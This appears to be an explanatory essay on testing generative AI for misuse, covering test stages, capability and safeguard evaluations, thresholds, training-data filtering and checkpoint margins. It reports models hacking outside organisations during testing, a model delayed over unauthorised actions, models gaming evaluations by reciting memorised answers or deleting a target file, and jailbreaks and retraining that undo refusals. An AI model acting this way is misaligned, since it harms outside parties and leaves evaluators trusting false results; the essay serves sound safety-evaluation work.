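# Testing generative AI for misuse: when to do it, and how the results should decide release

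## What misuse testing is and where it can be done

Misuse testing assesses whether people could use a generative AI model to cause harm, and how much the model would help them. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or computer code, and the possible harms range from a forged voice message to a biological weapon. Developers test their own models, sometimes with invited outsiders, and use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

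On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that after internal tests of an upcoming model called Astra, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its testing, slowed work on the model and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unreported security holes and develop attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing each step. OpenAI launched Astra two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

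The release came 27 days after the first public warning. To judge whether OpenAI ran the process well, we would also need to know which tests it ran, which version of the model it tested, and how much it could still change once it had the results.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm, at any level of severity. In a malfunction, the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in late September over malfunction rather than misuse by a malicious user. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

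Misuse and malfunction overlap in practice. OpenAI designed its extra safety work on the first Astra to address both abusive users and unauthorised actions by the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations during testing. A developer therefore has to secure the test environment before it tests for dangerous cyber skills, so some of the work must start earlier than it would if misuse were the only concern.

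Within misuse, severity changes the kind of evidence a developer can wait for. Severe misuse could cause mass casualties or very large damage, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Everyday abuse is frequent misuse that harms individuals: fraud, harassment, sexual imagery made without consent. Everyday abuse produces cases to count and learn from. With severe misuse, the first confirmed case may be the catastrophe. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) keeps roughly this division, with child safety, harassment and sexual content in one part and weapons and cyberattacks in another. (A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results.)

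### Capability and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do for a harmful purpose when its safeguards are absent or switched off. A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks stop people from getting harmful help.

Google DeepMind's cyber tests measure capability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, but in a newer set it solved none of the 13 end to end. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes tests of safeguards. xAI measured how often its model refused explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime. It then applied jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around refusals, and checked whether the model answered requests it would have refused without them.

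Capability and safeguard results each mislead when read alone. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, summarising OpenAI's own figures, gives Astra a refusal rate of 91.5% on prohibited requests in cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. Judged on capability alone, Astra would look like the OpenAI model least suited to release.

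The refusal rate can also mislead on its own. At 91.5%, the model failed to refuse about one prohibited request in twelve, and how much that helps an attacker depends entirely on the model's capability. A single failure to refuse by a strong model may give away a working exploit, while a weak model that refuses nothing may give every caller only textbook material with errors in it. The rate applies only to the requests in that test, and a patient attacker will write others.

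Testing a model's capabilities with its safeguards in place is a common mistake, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) recommends testing several variants of a system, since bad actors may get hold of one without guardrails. Developers of open-weight models should assume this will happen, because anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters.

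Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort made to get a model's best performance through tools, prompting or extra training. Goldstein and Sastry describe a "capability elicitation problem", in which testers conclude that a model cannot do something when they may just not have found the way to make it do so. They cite a finding that adding "Take a deep breath" to a prompt improved performance. A stronger check is to train the model for the dangerous task. If it still fails, it is unlikely to manage the task without that training, though even this is not conclusive.

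### Six stages

Testing is possible at six stages of a model's development and use. One is training, when developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular moments. Testers can examine these while training continues. Another is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model for real work, before or without public release.

| Stage | What exists to test | What the developer can still change | Rough cost of a change |
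| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | A written plan, earlier models, forecasts of what the new one will do | Purpose, scale, type of output, whether to start at all | Days of staff time |
| Data | The training material, before the model has learned from it | What goes in and what the developer filters out | Days to weeks; a new training run if the problem surfaces later |
| Training | Checkpoints, mostly without their final safeguards | Later training material, refusal training, whether to continue | Weeks of delay and some wasted computing |
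| Internal deployment | A nearly finished model with real tools, in staff hands | Staff access, network isolation, monitoring, further training | Weeks of slower research |
| Release | The finished model with its filters, account checks and product | Safeguards, who gets access, the launch date | Weeks to months of lost revenue and lead |
| After release | Real use: logs, complaints, incidents | Filters, accounts, access, withdrawal; almost nothing once the weights are public | Disruption for customers, on top of harm already done |

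Two delays announced in 2026 give a rough sense of how much time precautions can take. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, The National CIO Review reported. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a defence of the company covered by Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*. *Claude Mythos*, an April post by the blogger thezvi, explained that releasing the model publicly would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all major software, so Anthropic gave it to cybersecurity firms to patch those flaws first.

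Delay early in development also costs money. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a six-week postponement of the early training of Anthropic's next model, a precaution the company did not attribute to any particular risk. Dropping a dataset or a feature from a plan costs little, but idle weeks cost a large developer money at any stage.

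Internal deployment has its own row because an unreleased model can already do damage. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not eliminate risk, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). An employee, or an intruder with an employee's login, may be able to misuse a version that has no filters yet.

These stages protect people only if someone can stop the work at each one. A decision point is a moment when work must pause until someone with authority has reviewed the evidence. A threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a stated action becomes mandatory. The reviewer may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Besides approving or refusing release, a developer can choose staged release,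 giving a few users access first and widening it as evidence accumulates.

### Why early and late tests pull apart

Testers learn little about the final product from an early test and far more from a late one, but by then the results are harder to act on. Most of the difficult choices in misuse testing stem from this tradeoff.

Early test results are a poor guide to how the released model will behave because the model keeps changing. Later training and new tools add abilities, and the safeguards may not exist yet when the test is run. Tests close to launch can have the same weakness. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of the Grok 4.20 checkpoint, so their findings apply to the released model only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

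By the time the finished product exists, the developer has paid to build it and may have promised a release date. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees who believe their company wants to ship have an incentive to downplay risks or to avoid testing for new ones. The remedies left at that point also tend to affect customers. OpenAI, for example, warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow, pause or stop tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

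A partial solution is to let weak early evidence trigger action that is easy to take and reverse. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule the capability out, more than three weeks before it concluded that the capability was there. Goldstein and Sastry propose a safety margin: if a model fails at a harmful task but comes close enough that later improvements could let it succeed, testers should treat the misuse as plausible. Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold alongside its "critical capability levels", the levels at which it considers that a model could pose severe risk without further mitigations. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold for cyberattacks but, in the company's judgement, did not reach the critical level. Any such margin will produce false alarms, and one wide enough to catch every dangerous model will delay some harmless ones.

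### Google's four kinds of evaluation

Since no single test works at every stage, developers run several kinds. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety*, guidance last updated in November 2024, divides them by who does the testing and when:

- Development evaluations run throughout training and fine-tuning. They compare the model with its launch criteria, using adversarial questions or public benchmarks, and show whether a fix has worked.
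- Assurance evaluations usually come at the end of major milestones or training runs. A group outside the development team runs them for governance and review, and they cover dangerous capabilities such as biological hazards and cyberattacks as well as ordinary safety policies.
- Red-teaming is testing by people or programs that act as an adversary would. Google assigns it to specialist teams and gives it less structure than the other tests, so that it can turn up weaknesses nobody had written a question for.
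- External evaluations come from independent experts, who can design their own tests.

The most useful part of this arrangement is the separation between development and assurance. The assurance group strictly controls its test data and passes only high-level findings back to developers. Without this separation, test questions can leak into training and raise the model's score without improving its behaviour on unfamiliar requests.

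Google has since changed the labels it uses for these tests. The Gemini 3 Pro card lists development evaluations, human red-teaming, automated red-teaming, and pre-release ethics and safety reviews, with separate testing for severe risks. Specialists outside the model team still do the red-teaming and give that team only high-level findings.

Outsiders judging a developer should not rely on the labels given to its tests. In April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the latest Gemini model had gone through development and assurance evaluations before release, but the company had still not published the model card it called "forthcoming". Outsiders could learn from this that tests had taken place, but not how the model performed.

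### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein and Sastry sort the evidence into three types. Evidence of plausibility shows whether a system can serve a given misuse at all, even once. Evidence of performance shows how well, reliably and cheaply it does so. Evidence of observed use shows whether people actually use it that way.

Red-teaming is the usual way to test whether misuse is plausible, and it need not produce the harmful thing itself. For example, a model that designs novel harmless chemicals might plausibly design harmful ones. But people can easily read too much into this evidence. In a 2023 exercise that Goldstein and Sastry discuss, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to build them. The result drew attention from policymakers, but the exercise had not compared the chatbot with a search engine. Follow-up studies that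 did make this comparison found more mixed results.

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the tools they already had. Marginal risk, a related term, is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools make possible. Both belong to performance, which testers study through benchmarks, experiments and cost estimates. In one field experiment, researchers sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 US state legislators, whose offices answered the AI-written ones only a few per cent less often. This is good evidence about using AI to fake public opinion. Nobody can ethically run an equivalent experiment for a bioweapon, so performance tests for severe misuse rely on proxies.

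Evidence of observed use comes from monitoring by the developer, from journalists and other investigators, and from incident databases. It corrects wrong guesses about who the attackers are. According to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts in the 1980s feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. However, covert users try to avoid detection, and those who get caught may not be representative.

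Across the six stages, plausibility testing can begin on checkpoints, performance testing needs a nearly finished model, and observing use mostly has to wait for release, so the most direct evidence comes last. The order isn't rigid, since testers who see misuse after release may return to a plausibility question they had missed.

Published tests have mostly measured what models can do rather than what happens when people use them. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that capability tests are necessary but insufficient, because harm also depends on how people interact with a system and on the institutions around it. In the accompanying survey, summarised by Weidinger and Isaac (2023) in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, 85.6% of evaluations assessed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% wider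 effects on society. The survey covered safety in general and is three years old, so the shares for misuse testing today may well differ.

Goldstein and Sastry's scheme applies only to misuses somebody has thought of, and better testing cannot close that gap. Their example is a model with a synthetic voice and access to a radio, which might intrude on air traffic channels and cause accidents. Nobody tests for this misuse if it is missing from the threat model, the written account of who might misuse a model, for what, by which steps, and where the model would help.

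## Before training: deciding what to test for

A developer can write the threat model and most of the test plan before the AI model exists. For the plan, the developer names the decision the test will inform, uses the threat model to identify the step where an AI model would help an attacker most, and chooses a measurable proxy for that step. The developer then sets a threshold and the action to take if a model crosses it.

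In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) take a cybersecurity example through nearly the same sequence. They write as practitioners at the company Pattern Labs and leave experimental validation of their advice to future work. Each choice in their example narrows the next.

### From a decision to a threshold

In the example, a decision maker must decide whether to approve an AI system for use, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Before anyone designs a test, the decision maker chooses whether experts will interpret the results or an automatic system will turn the scores into a verdict. Here experts will read the results and decide, looking one year ahead and only at infrastructure in their own jurisdiction. Those limits save work later because, for example, nobody has to write a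 nuclear scenario if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants.

The decision maker then defines the threat model, which covers every kind of infrastructure but limits the attackers to insiders, meaning developers who already work at the site.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the US standards agency NIST, recommends writing "threat profiles" before training. Each profile describes the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself. The institute then recommends estimating likelihood and impact for each profile, counting only the risk the model adds.

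Writing out the chain of tasks shows where a model matters. In a phone fraud with a cloned voice, for example, the criminal has to choose a victim, find a recording, copy the voice, hold the conversation and move the money. A model might do all of the copying and most of the talking but be no help in moving the money. The institute similarly says that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk from weapons more than the model does.

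Gekker and colleagues decide what to test by looking for capabilities that remove a bottleneck, solve the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. Their insider can already program and knows the site, so they rule out general coding skill and outside research on the target. The insider lacks a way to get from one machine on the network to more important ones while still running malicious code. Security specialists call this lateral movement, and it is the capability to measure.

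The stand-in has to resemble the real obstacle. Malicious code that ordinary security products would catch poses little danger to a monitored network, so the test runs the model's code against such products. The decision maker can pick products that meet the certification standard for local infrastructure and are in use now or will be next year. The model reaches the threshold if, in 10% of attempts, its code spreads through the network and does damage, such as wiping the server it runs on.

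The example gives no derivation for the 10%, and whether it is too high depends on how often an attacker can retry. If failed attempts went unnoticed and each had the same chance of success, an insider would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven tries, and about a 90% chance in 22. If the first failure set off an alarm, the total chance of success would be 10%. The number of test runs also matters, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all of 20 runs about one time in eight, and the testers would report that it had never succeeded.

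The example also omits the last part of the plan, the action that follows from the result. Its experts will make "an informed decision", which postpones the argument about what a score of 10% means. A complete plan would state the action and name the person who has to sign off on it. For instance, the developer might withhold the model from unverified users until a safeguard evaluation shows that the protections hold.

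### Tests chosen because they are easy

Developers are often short of time, so they are tempted to start from a ready-made test and work backwards to the threat. Gekker and colleagues give the example of CSAW, a hacking competition whose puzzles several teams have used to measure cyber capability. Some of those puzzles test general computer science, such as finding a way through a maze, so a good score on them is not evidence that a model can break into a computer system.

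A worse flaw affects the biology questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a standard public multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. A developer who skipped that step could record a worrying score for a model that knew no biology.

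Models can also pass a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. In one case that Gekker and colleagues describe, a model had to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. It wrote out the command and the correct result without opening the file, because the puzzle had been in its training data. In another case, a model had to produce output identical to a certain file. It deleted the file, returned nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

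If a model has internet access during a test, it can look up a published solution, but without access the test no longer resembles a real attack, since real attackers are online. Developers also have a safety reason to keep tests offline, because models from several companies have hacked outside organisations during testing. Writing new puzzles helps prevent models from looking up answers, and a closed network with realistic tools helps make offline tests more realistic. Both take months of specialist work, which is a good reason to begin before training.

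The scoring method should also depend on the threat model. Pass-or-fail scoring gives zero to a model that completes 90% of an attack and fails at the end. That may be fair if the concern is a model attacking without human help. If the concern is uplift, meaning how much the model helps a human attacker, the share of sub-tasks it can complete is a better measure, because the attacker could finish the last step alone.

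### Why the threshold comes before the result

Gekker and colleagues say a threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and allow experts who look at the results to agree on whether the model has crossed it. They want disagreements to come up while the test is being designed, because a dispute at the final assessment does far more damage.

Before training, nobody knows whether the model will exceed a given threshold, so people debating where to set it have to argue about the danger. Once the score is in, everyone can see which proposed thresholds would block release, and Goldstein and Sastry's point about employees who expect their company to ship applies in full. If a model scores 12% and no threshold has been written down, somebody will find a respectable argument for setting it at 15%, which would allow release.

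A vague threshold causes the same trouble even if the developer wrote it down years earlier. A threshold such as "significant help to a novice" won't trigger any action, because anyone who dislikes the consequence can dispute the word "significant". The developer can easily check for this problem by inventing a few sets of results and asking several experts whether each one crosses the threshold. If the experts disagree, they will also disagree about real results.

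*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, begins with how much risk is acceptable, ideally expressed as a probability and a severity per unit of time. From this risk tolerance it derives pairs of thresholds, one for the model's capability and one for the safeguards that must be in place when the model reaches it. In the paper's invented example, the tolerance is a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million in economic damage. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the developer must reach a stated level of security against theft of the model, or stop development until it does.

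The attraction of this approach is that the number has a reason behind it. Campos and colleagues compare aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They criticise AI companies' safety policies, as these stood in early 2025, for defining no such tolerance. Without one, they argue, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less and less adequate to what the models can do. (The companies' own thresholds come up later, with release decisions.)

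It is hard to turn a test score into a probability of disaster. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts on, for example, which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points. They concede that such links remain hard to establish. Gekker and colleagues prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds, since people can check whether a model has crossed one. The two approaches are easy to combine. The capability threshold should be binding, and the risk estimate behind it should be on file so that critics can challenge it and later teams can correct it.

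NIST's draft lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put risk thresholds first among the five changes it requested in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). The guidance is voluntary, and the latest step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the close of a consultation in March 2025. The draft's value is as a checklist of documents that an outsider can ask a developer for, such as the list of threat profiles, the reasons for choosing them, and the concrete steps planned in case the safeguards prove inadequate.

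### How much can be done before the training run

Campos and colleagues argue that most risk work belongs in the planning phase, before the final training run begins. One reason is that strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, so a developer that waits for test results before starting will have a dangerous model and no secure place to keep it. The other is that commercial pressure grows as the release date approaches. If the threat models, tolerances, thresholds and safeguards are ready, the developer only has to measure the model and red-team it for unforeseen dangers during training and before release.

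The lead-time argument seems to me the stronger of the two. Earlier preparation might have shortened a delay like OpenAI's two-week training pause. Pressure is harder to avoid, because a company that has booked the computing power for a large run already has a lot at stake.

Plans made this early also go out of date. Campos and colleagues mention models that can take in very long documents. A risk assessment might assume that a model can only help with biology it learned in training, but a user could paste in the missing papers. Campos and colleagues expect developers to revise their thresholds when red-teaming finds a problem like this. A developer can revise thresholds and still set them in advance, as long as it dates each change, gives the reason, and makes the change before the next round of tests.

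### Forecasts from smaller and earlier models

A developer can prepare better if it has some idea which thresholds the new model will cross. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends looking at similar models already in wide use, because there is evidence of how people have misused them and which safeguards worked. The developer should write down how the planned model differs and how uncertain that makes the comparison. If a weaker model already poses a misuse risk, the developer should make testing for that risk its top priority.

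Scaling laws are the more mathematical method. A developer trains a series of small models, fits a curve relating computing power, data and model size to their error in predicting text, and extends the curve to the size it plans to build. Campos and colleagues propose using such curves to anticipate which capability thresholds a model will reach and prepare safeguards, and checking these forecasts with measurements during training.

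These forecasts fail because text prediction improves smoothly while the skill that matters may not show up at all in small models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to study medical knowledge. They found the smaller models too weak for standard medical exams to give any signal, so they used the exams only on the largest. They had chosen medicine because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. If all the small models score no better than guessing, a large model might also fail, or it might pass easily.

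A partial remedy is to measure how much probability a small model assigns to the correct answer, whether or not it would choose that answer, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did in *DETER*. This probability can change while the exam score is still flat. The method suits questions with a known answer, but I expect it to help less with a long cyberattack, where success depends on many steps in a row.

The institute considers size, data and computing power useful rules of thumb, but with limited precision and an uncertain relation to misuse. When a forecast is uncertain and its range includes a dangerous outcome, the institute suggests measuring more often during training and planning for more safeguards. A forecast can therefore justify preparing for a threshold early, but it is a poor reason to leave out a test.

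### Reviewing the proposal

The earliest decision point is when a funder agrees to pay for the work. Funders already ask about the effects of research, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that their questions tend to focus on public benefit and societal needs. Applicants therefore have little to gain from volunteering a list of possible harms.

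Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to change that incentive. Applicants to participating grant programmes submit a short statement with their proposal, naming the project's main risks to society and explaining how its design will reduce them. According to Stanford, the funder first judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund. A panel from several disciplines then comments, asks questions and may request changes. Researchers receive the money only after completing the review, so the review includes people who would never have volunteered for one.

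The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year (*ESR*, 2021). In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the US National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million in research funds, by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects, second only to bias at 80%.

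The 58% is encouraging, but it measures how people felt. Without a comparison group, it cannot show what they would have done without the review, and some would have made the change anyway. "Influenced" covers anything from an extra paragraph to a new research plan. The researchers also depended on the same programme for money and may have wanted to sound appreciative. The figure includes every ethical issue the panel raised, so it provides little evidence about misuse, and it does not measure whether anyone outside the university came to less harm.

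In one case from the Stanford letter, a team proposed software to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised, with help from an example risk in the template, that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They promised to publicise its intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought this too weak for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The team then consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The review led its organisers to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

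With only a form to fill in, the team in that case would have finished the review at its first promise. The review continued because a panel could respond and the funds had not yet been released. If the panel finds that no feasible safeguard is enough, it tells the funder. Reviews become paperwork when nobody can withhold anything, or when nobody checks a year later which promises the team kept. A company could withhold computing power instead of a grant, by refusing to schedule a training run until a named person has accepted the threat model.

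### Whether to publish the method, the data or the code

Researchers have to decide what to release as well as what to build. Conferences catch problems late, when the dataset or tool already exists and other people may have copies. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) recounts that in 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted several papers on conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds. The organisers of ICLR, another of the largest, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023.

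It helps to decide separately whether to release each thing a project produces. The *Deep Ignorance* project, by O'Brien and colleagues, removed biological-threat material from training data. The team published its method, code and models, but held back the documents that the filter had taken out. The models were weaker than other open models of their size, so they added little risk. But an attacker who wants to retrain a filtered model needs the kind of text in those documents, and the team thought good text might be the attacker's main bottleneck.

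It is less clear how much the withholding achieved. The original text collection and the filtering code are public, so a capable person could in principle repeat the sorting. This took the team about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which is a real obstacle for an amateur but a small one for a funded group.

Some options, such as using a stand-in for dangerous material, are available only at the proposal stage. The two studies that used medicine as a stand-in could publish their code without circulating anything about weapons. Once a team has built its experiment around the dangerous material, it can only release that material or withhold it.

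### Taking dangerous material out of the training data

Before training, a developer can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that cannot easily be added later. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, when it already has the dangerous knowledge, and anyone with the model's parameters can undo the refusals with a little more training. If the model was never trained on the dangerous material, there is less knowledge to recover.

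O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on the same amount of text but with different filters. They used another language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents relevant to biological threats, and treated any training document with at least two of those terms as suspect. The strong filter removed every suspect document, which was 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the more specialised data used in the last phase. The weaker filter did the same with the main data but passed suspect documents from the last phase to a small classifier, which kept about half of them. Running the two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

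The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats that gave no answer options to compare. On multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge somewhat further. Circuit breaking is later training that scrambles how the model processes harmful text.

The researchers attacked the filtered models by retraining them on the same scientific documents that had supplied the key terms, in two passes totaling about 300 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). The filtered models resisted over 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training. When the researchers retrained models on harmless encyclopedia text instead, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models were unaffected.

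The filtering caused no apparent net loss on tests of common sense, reading, and general knowledge outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues warn, however, that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. In a later study, Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medicine, and their billion-parameter model's error rose by 0.03 on general questions but by 0.44 on biology, the nearest subject they wanted to keep. This suggests that a developer that filters out dangerous virology should check how well its model can still help vaccine researchers.

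Filtering has several limits, and O'Brien and colleagues are frank about them:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in front of it. When the test supplied a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences survived retraining together with supplied text.
- In absolute terms 300 million tokens is not much. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips.
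- The models were small by current standards, and the tests covered background knowledge in multiple-choice form, which is some distance from making a weapon.
- Filtering seems to work for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It does much less against tendencies such as toxic language.

The last limit matters for everyday abuse. A scam message needs fluent, persuasive writing, which a model picks up from nearly everything it reads, so I doubt that any filter could remove the skill and leave a useful model. (Abuse imagery in training data is another problem again, and belongs with the tests for sexual imagery.)

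In a later study, Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability by the same amount with less damage to the model's ability in biology. Filtering also worked better as their models grew. Their largest token-filtered model took about 7,000 times as much computing to train as an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally well. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. In their tests, the token-filtered models also learned to refuse questions about the filtered subject better than the unfiltered models did, despite some worry that ignorance of a subject would make such refusals harder to teach.

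Glarou and Jaggi's results are more sobering. A billion-parameter model protected by filtering alone caught up with the unfiltered one after about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel. As a second defence, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many. In their smallest model, the second defence had only tripled the number of tokens needed, so its advantage may grow further with model size. But 2.1 million tokens of medical text is still very easy to find.

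Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 100,000 tokens isn't directly comparable to the 300 million that O'Brien's models withstood, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical articles as well as the unfiltered model did. Some of that recovery may come from learning the articles' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions about specific facts, and they used larger models and a different subject. Neither figure should be taken as the general strength of filtering.

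Companies that keep their models on their own servers can also filter training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train the model without the sensitive material and let trusted users access that material through a separate database. They also noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a developer used a filter like the ones in these experiments or just a short list of banned words.

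## During training and before staff use the model

Once training begins, the developer can check its forecasts by testing checkpoints (saved copies of the model) on separate machines. Early checkpoints are convenient for capability evaluations because the developer has not yet trained them to refuse requests.

A full evaluation takes specialists weeks, so they can't run one on every checkpoint. The developer has to decide in advance what will trigger one.

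### What triggers a test

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which doesn't oblige anyone to run a test at a particular time. A trigger creates that obligation by tying the test to an event that everyone involved can see.

A test can be triggered when training reaches a given amount of computing. Models tend to improve with each doubling of the computing used to train them, so it makes sense to count in doublings. But if a run uses computing at a steady rate, each doubling takes as long as the whole run up to that point. A model that has trained for 10 days doubles its total on day 20, then again on days 40 and 80. Tests triggered this way therefore become less frequent as the model gets stronger.

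A limit on the time between tests, such as one month, prevents long gaps near the end of training. Regular tests also catch improvements that use little computing. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A few weeks of this can change what a model can do by more than the computing total suggests, and so can better tools.

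The developer can also run cheap automated tests on every checkpoint, perhaps a few hundred tasks that a program can mark. If the score suddenly rises, the specialists start a full evaluation. The tasks have to relate to the bottleneck in the threat model, or the score won't rise when the dangerous skill improves.

Each trigger has a different blind spot, so the sensible rule is to use all of them and test when the first one fires.

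Testing early checkpoints also helps testers write better tests for later ones. More than 70 outside experts helped assess the risks of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and the company used what it learned to build evaluations around the weaknesses of earlier checkpoints.

### Why a checkpoint can understate the final model

A checkpoint from the middle of training lacks the abilities that later training will add, and it may also perform worse than its training so far would suggest. Developers commonly make large adjustments to a model for most of a training run and smaller ones towards the end. Those final small adjustments improve the model quickly, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run has not yet had them.

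A checkpoint from the first phase of training can also fail a task that it has the knowledge to do, because it has learned to continue text and may not follow instructions reliably. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, plan over many steps and use tools.

Testers can correct for some of this by finishing a copy of the model early. They give the copy a brief final training phase with small adjustments, a short course of instruction training and the tools an attacker would have, then test it. This costs far less than completing the run, but a few days of extra training only roughly substitute for months of it, so testers still need a safety margin below the threshold.

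### A worked example of the margin

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has set a threshold of 60 points on a test of cyberattack skills, and a checkpoint scores 42. The testers had little time to find the model's best performance. Longer efforts raised earlier models' scores by about 6 points, so the testers treat this score as 48. Scores have been rising by 5 points with each doubling of training compute.

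The margin is 60 − 48 = 12 points, which at 5 points per doubling is 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 doublings. The next test is therefore due within two doublings, when the model should score about 58.

If the testers had left out the 6 points for weak elicitation, they would have calculated a margin of 18 points, or 3.6 doublings, and might have waited for three doublings. By then the model would have been at about 63.

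The time a test takes also reduces the margin. Suppose the checkpoint came from day 20 of a run that uses compute at a steady rate. Total compute will have doubled twice by day 80, and the model will reach the threshold around day 105. A four-week evaluation that starts on day 80 ends on day 108, after the model has passed the threshold. The developer would have to start the evaluation a few days earlier or pause training while the testers work.

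Chance also affects the score. If the test consists of 100 separate pass-or-fail tasks, a score of 42 has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. The true score could therefore be 52, and adding the 6 points for elicitation would leave only 2 points of room, less than half a doubling. With 400 tasks, the margin of error falls to about 5 points. A developer with a small test set should therefore retest much sooner than the simple calculation suggests.

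The rate of improvement is the least reliable number in the example. If a new round of reinforcement learning raised it from 5 points per doubling to 8, the 12-point margin would last only 1.5 doublings. It is safer to use the steepest recent rise than the average over the whole run, and to retest after any change in the training method, regardless of how much total computing has been used.

### What a checkpoint result can lead to

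A checkpoint test is worth running only if the result can change the training. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level can't be released until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, so a High result at a checkpoint gives the safeguards team early warning. A "Critical" result affects the training itself, because at that level the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

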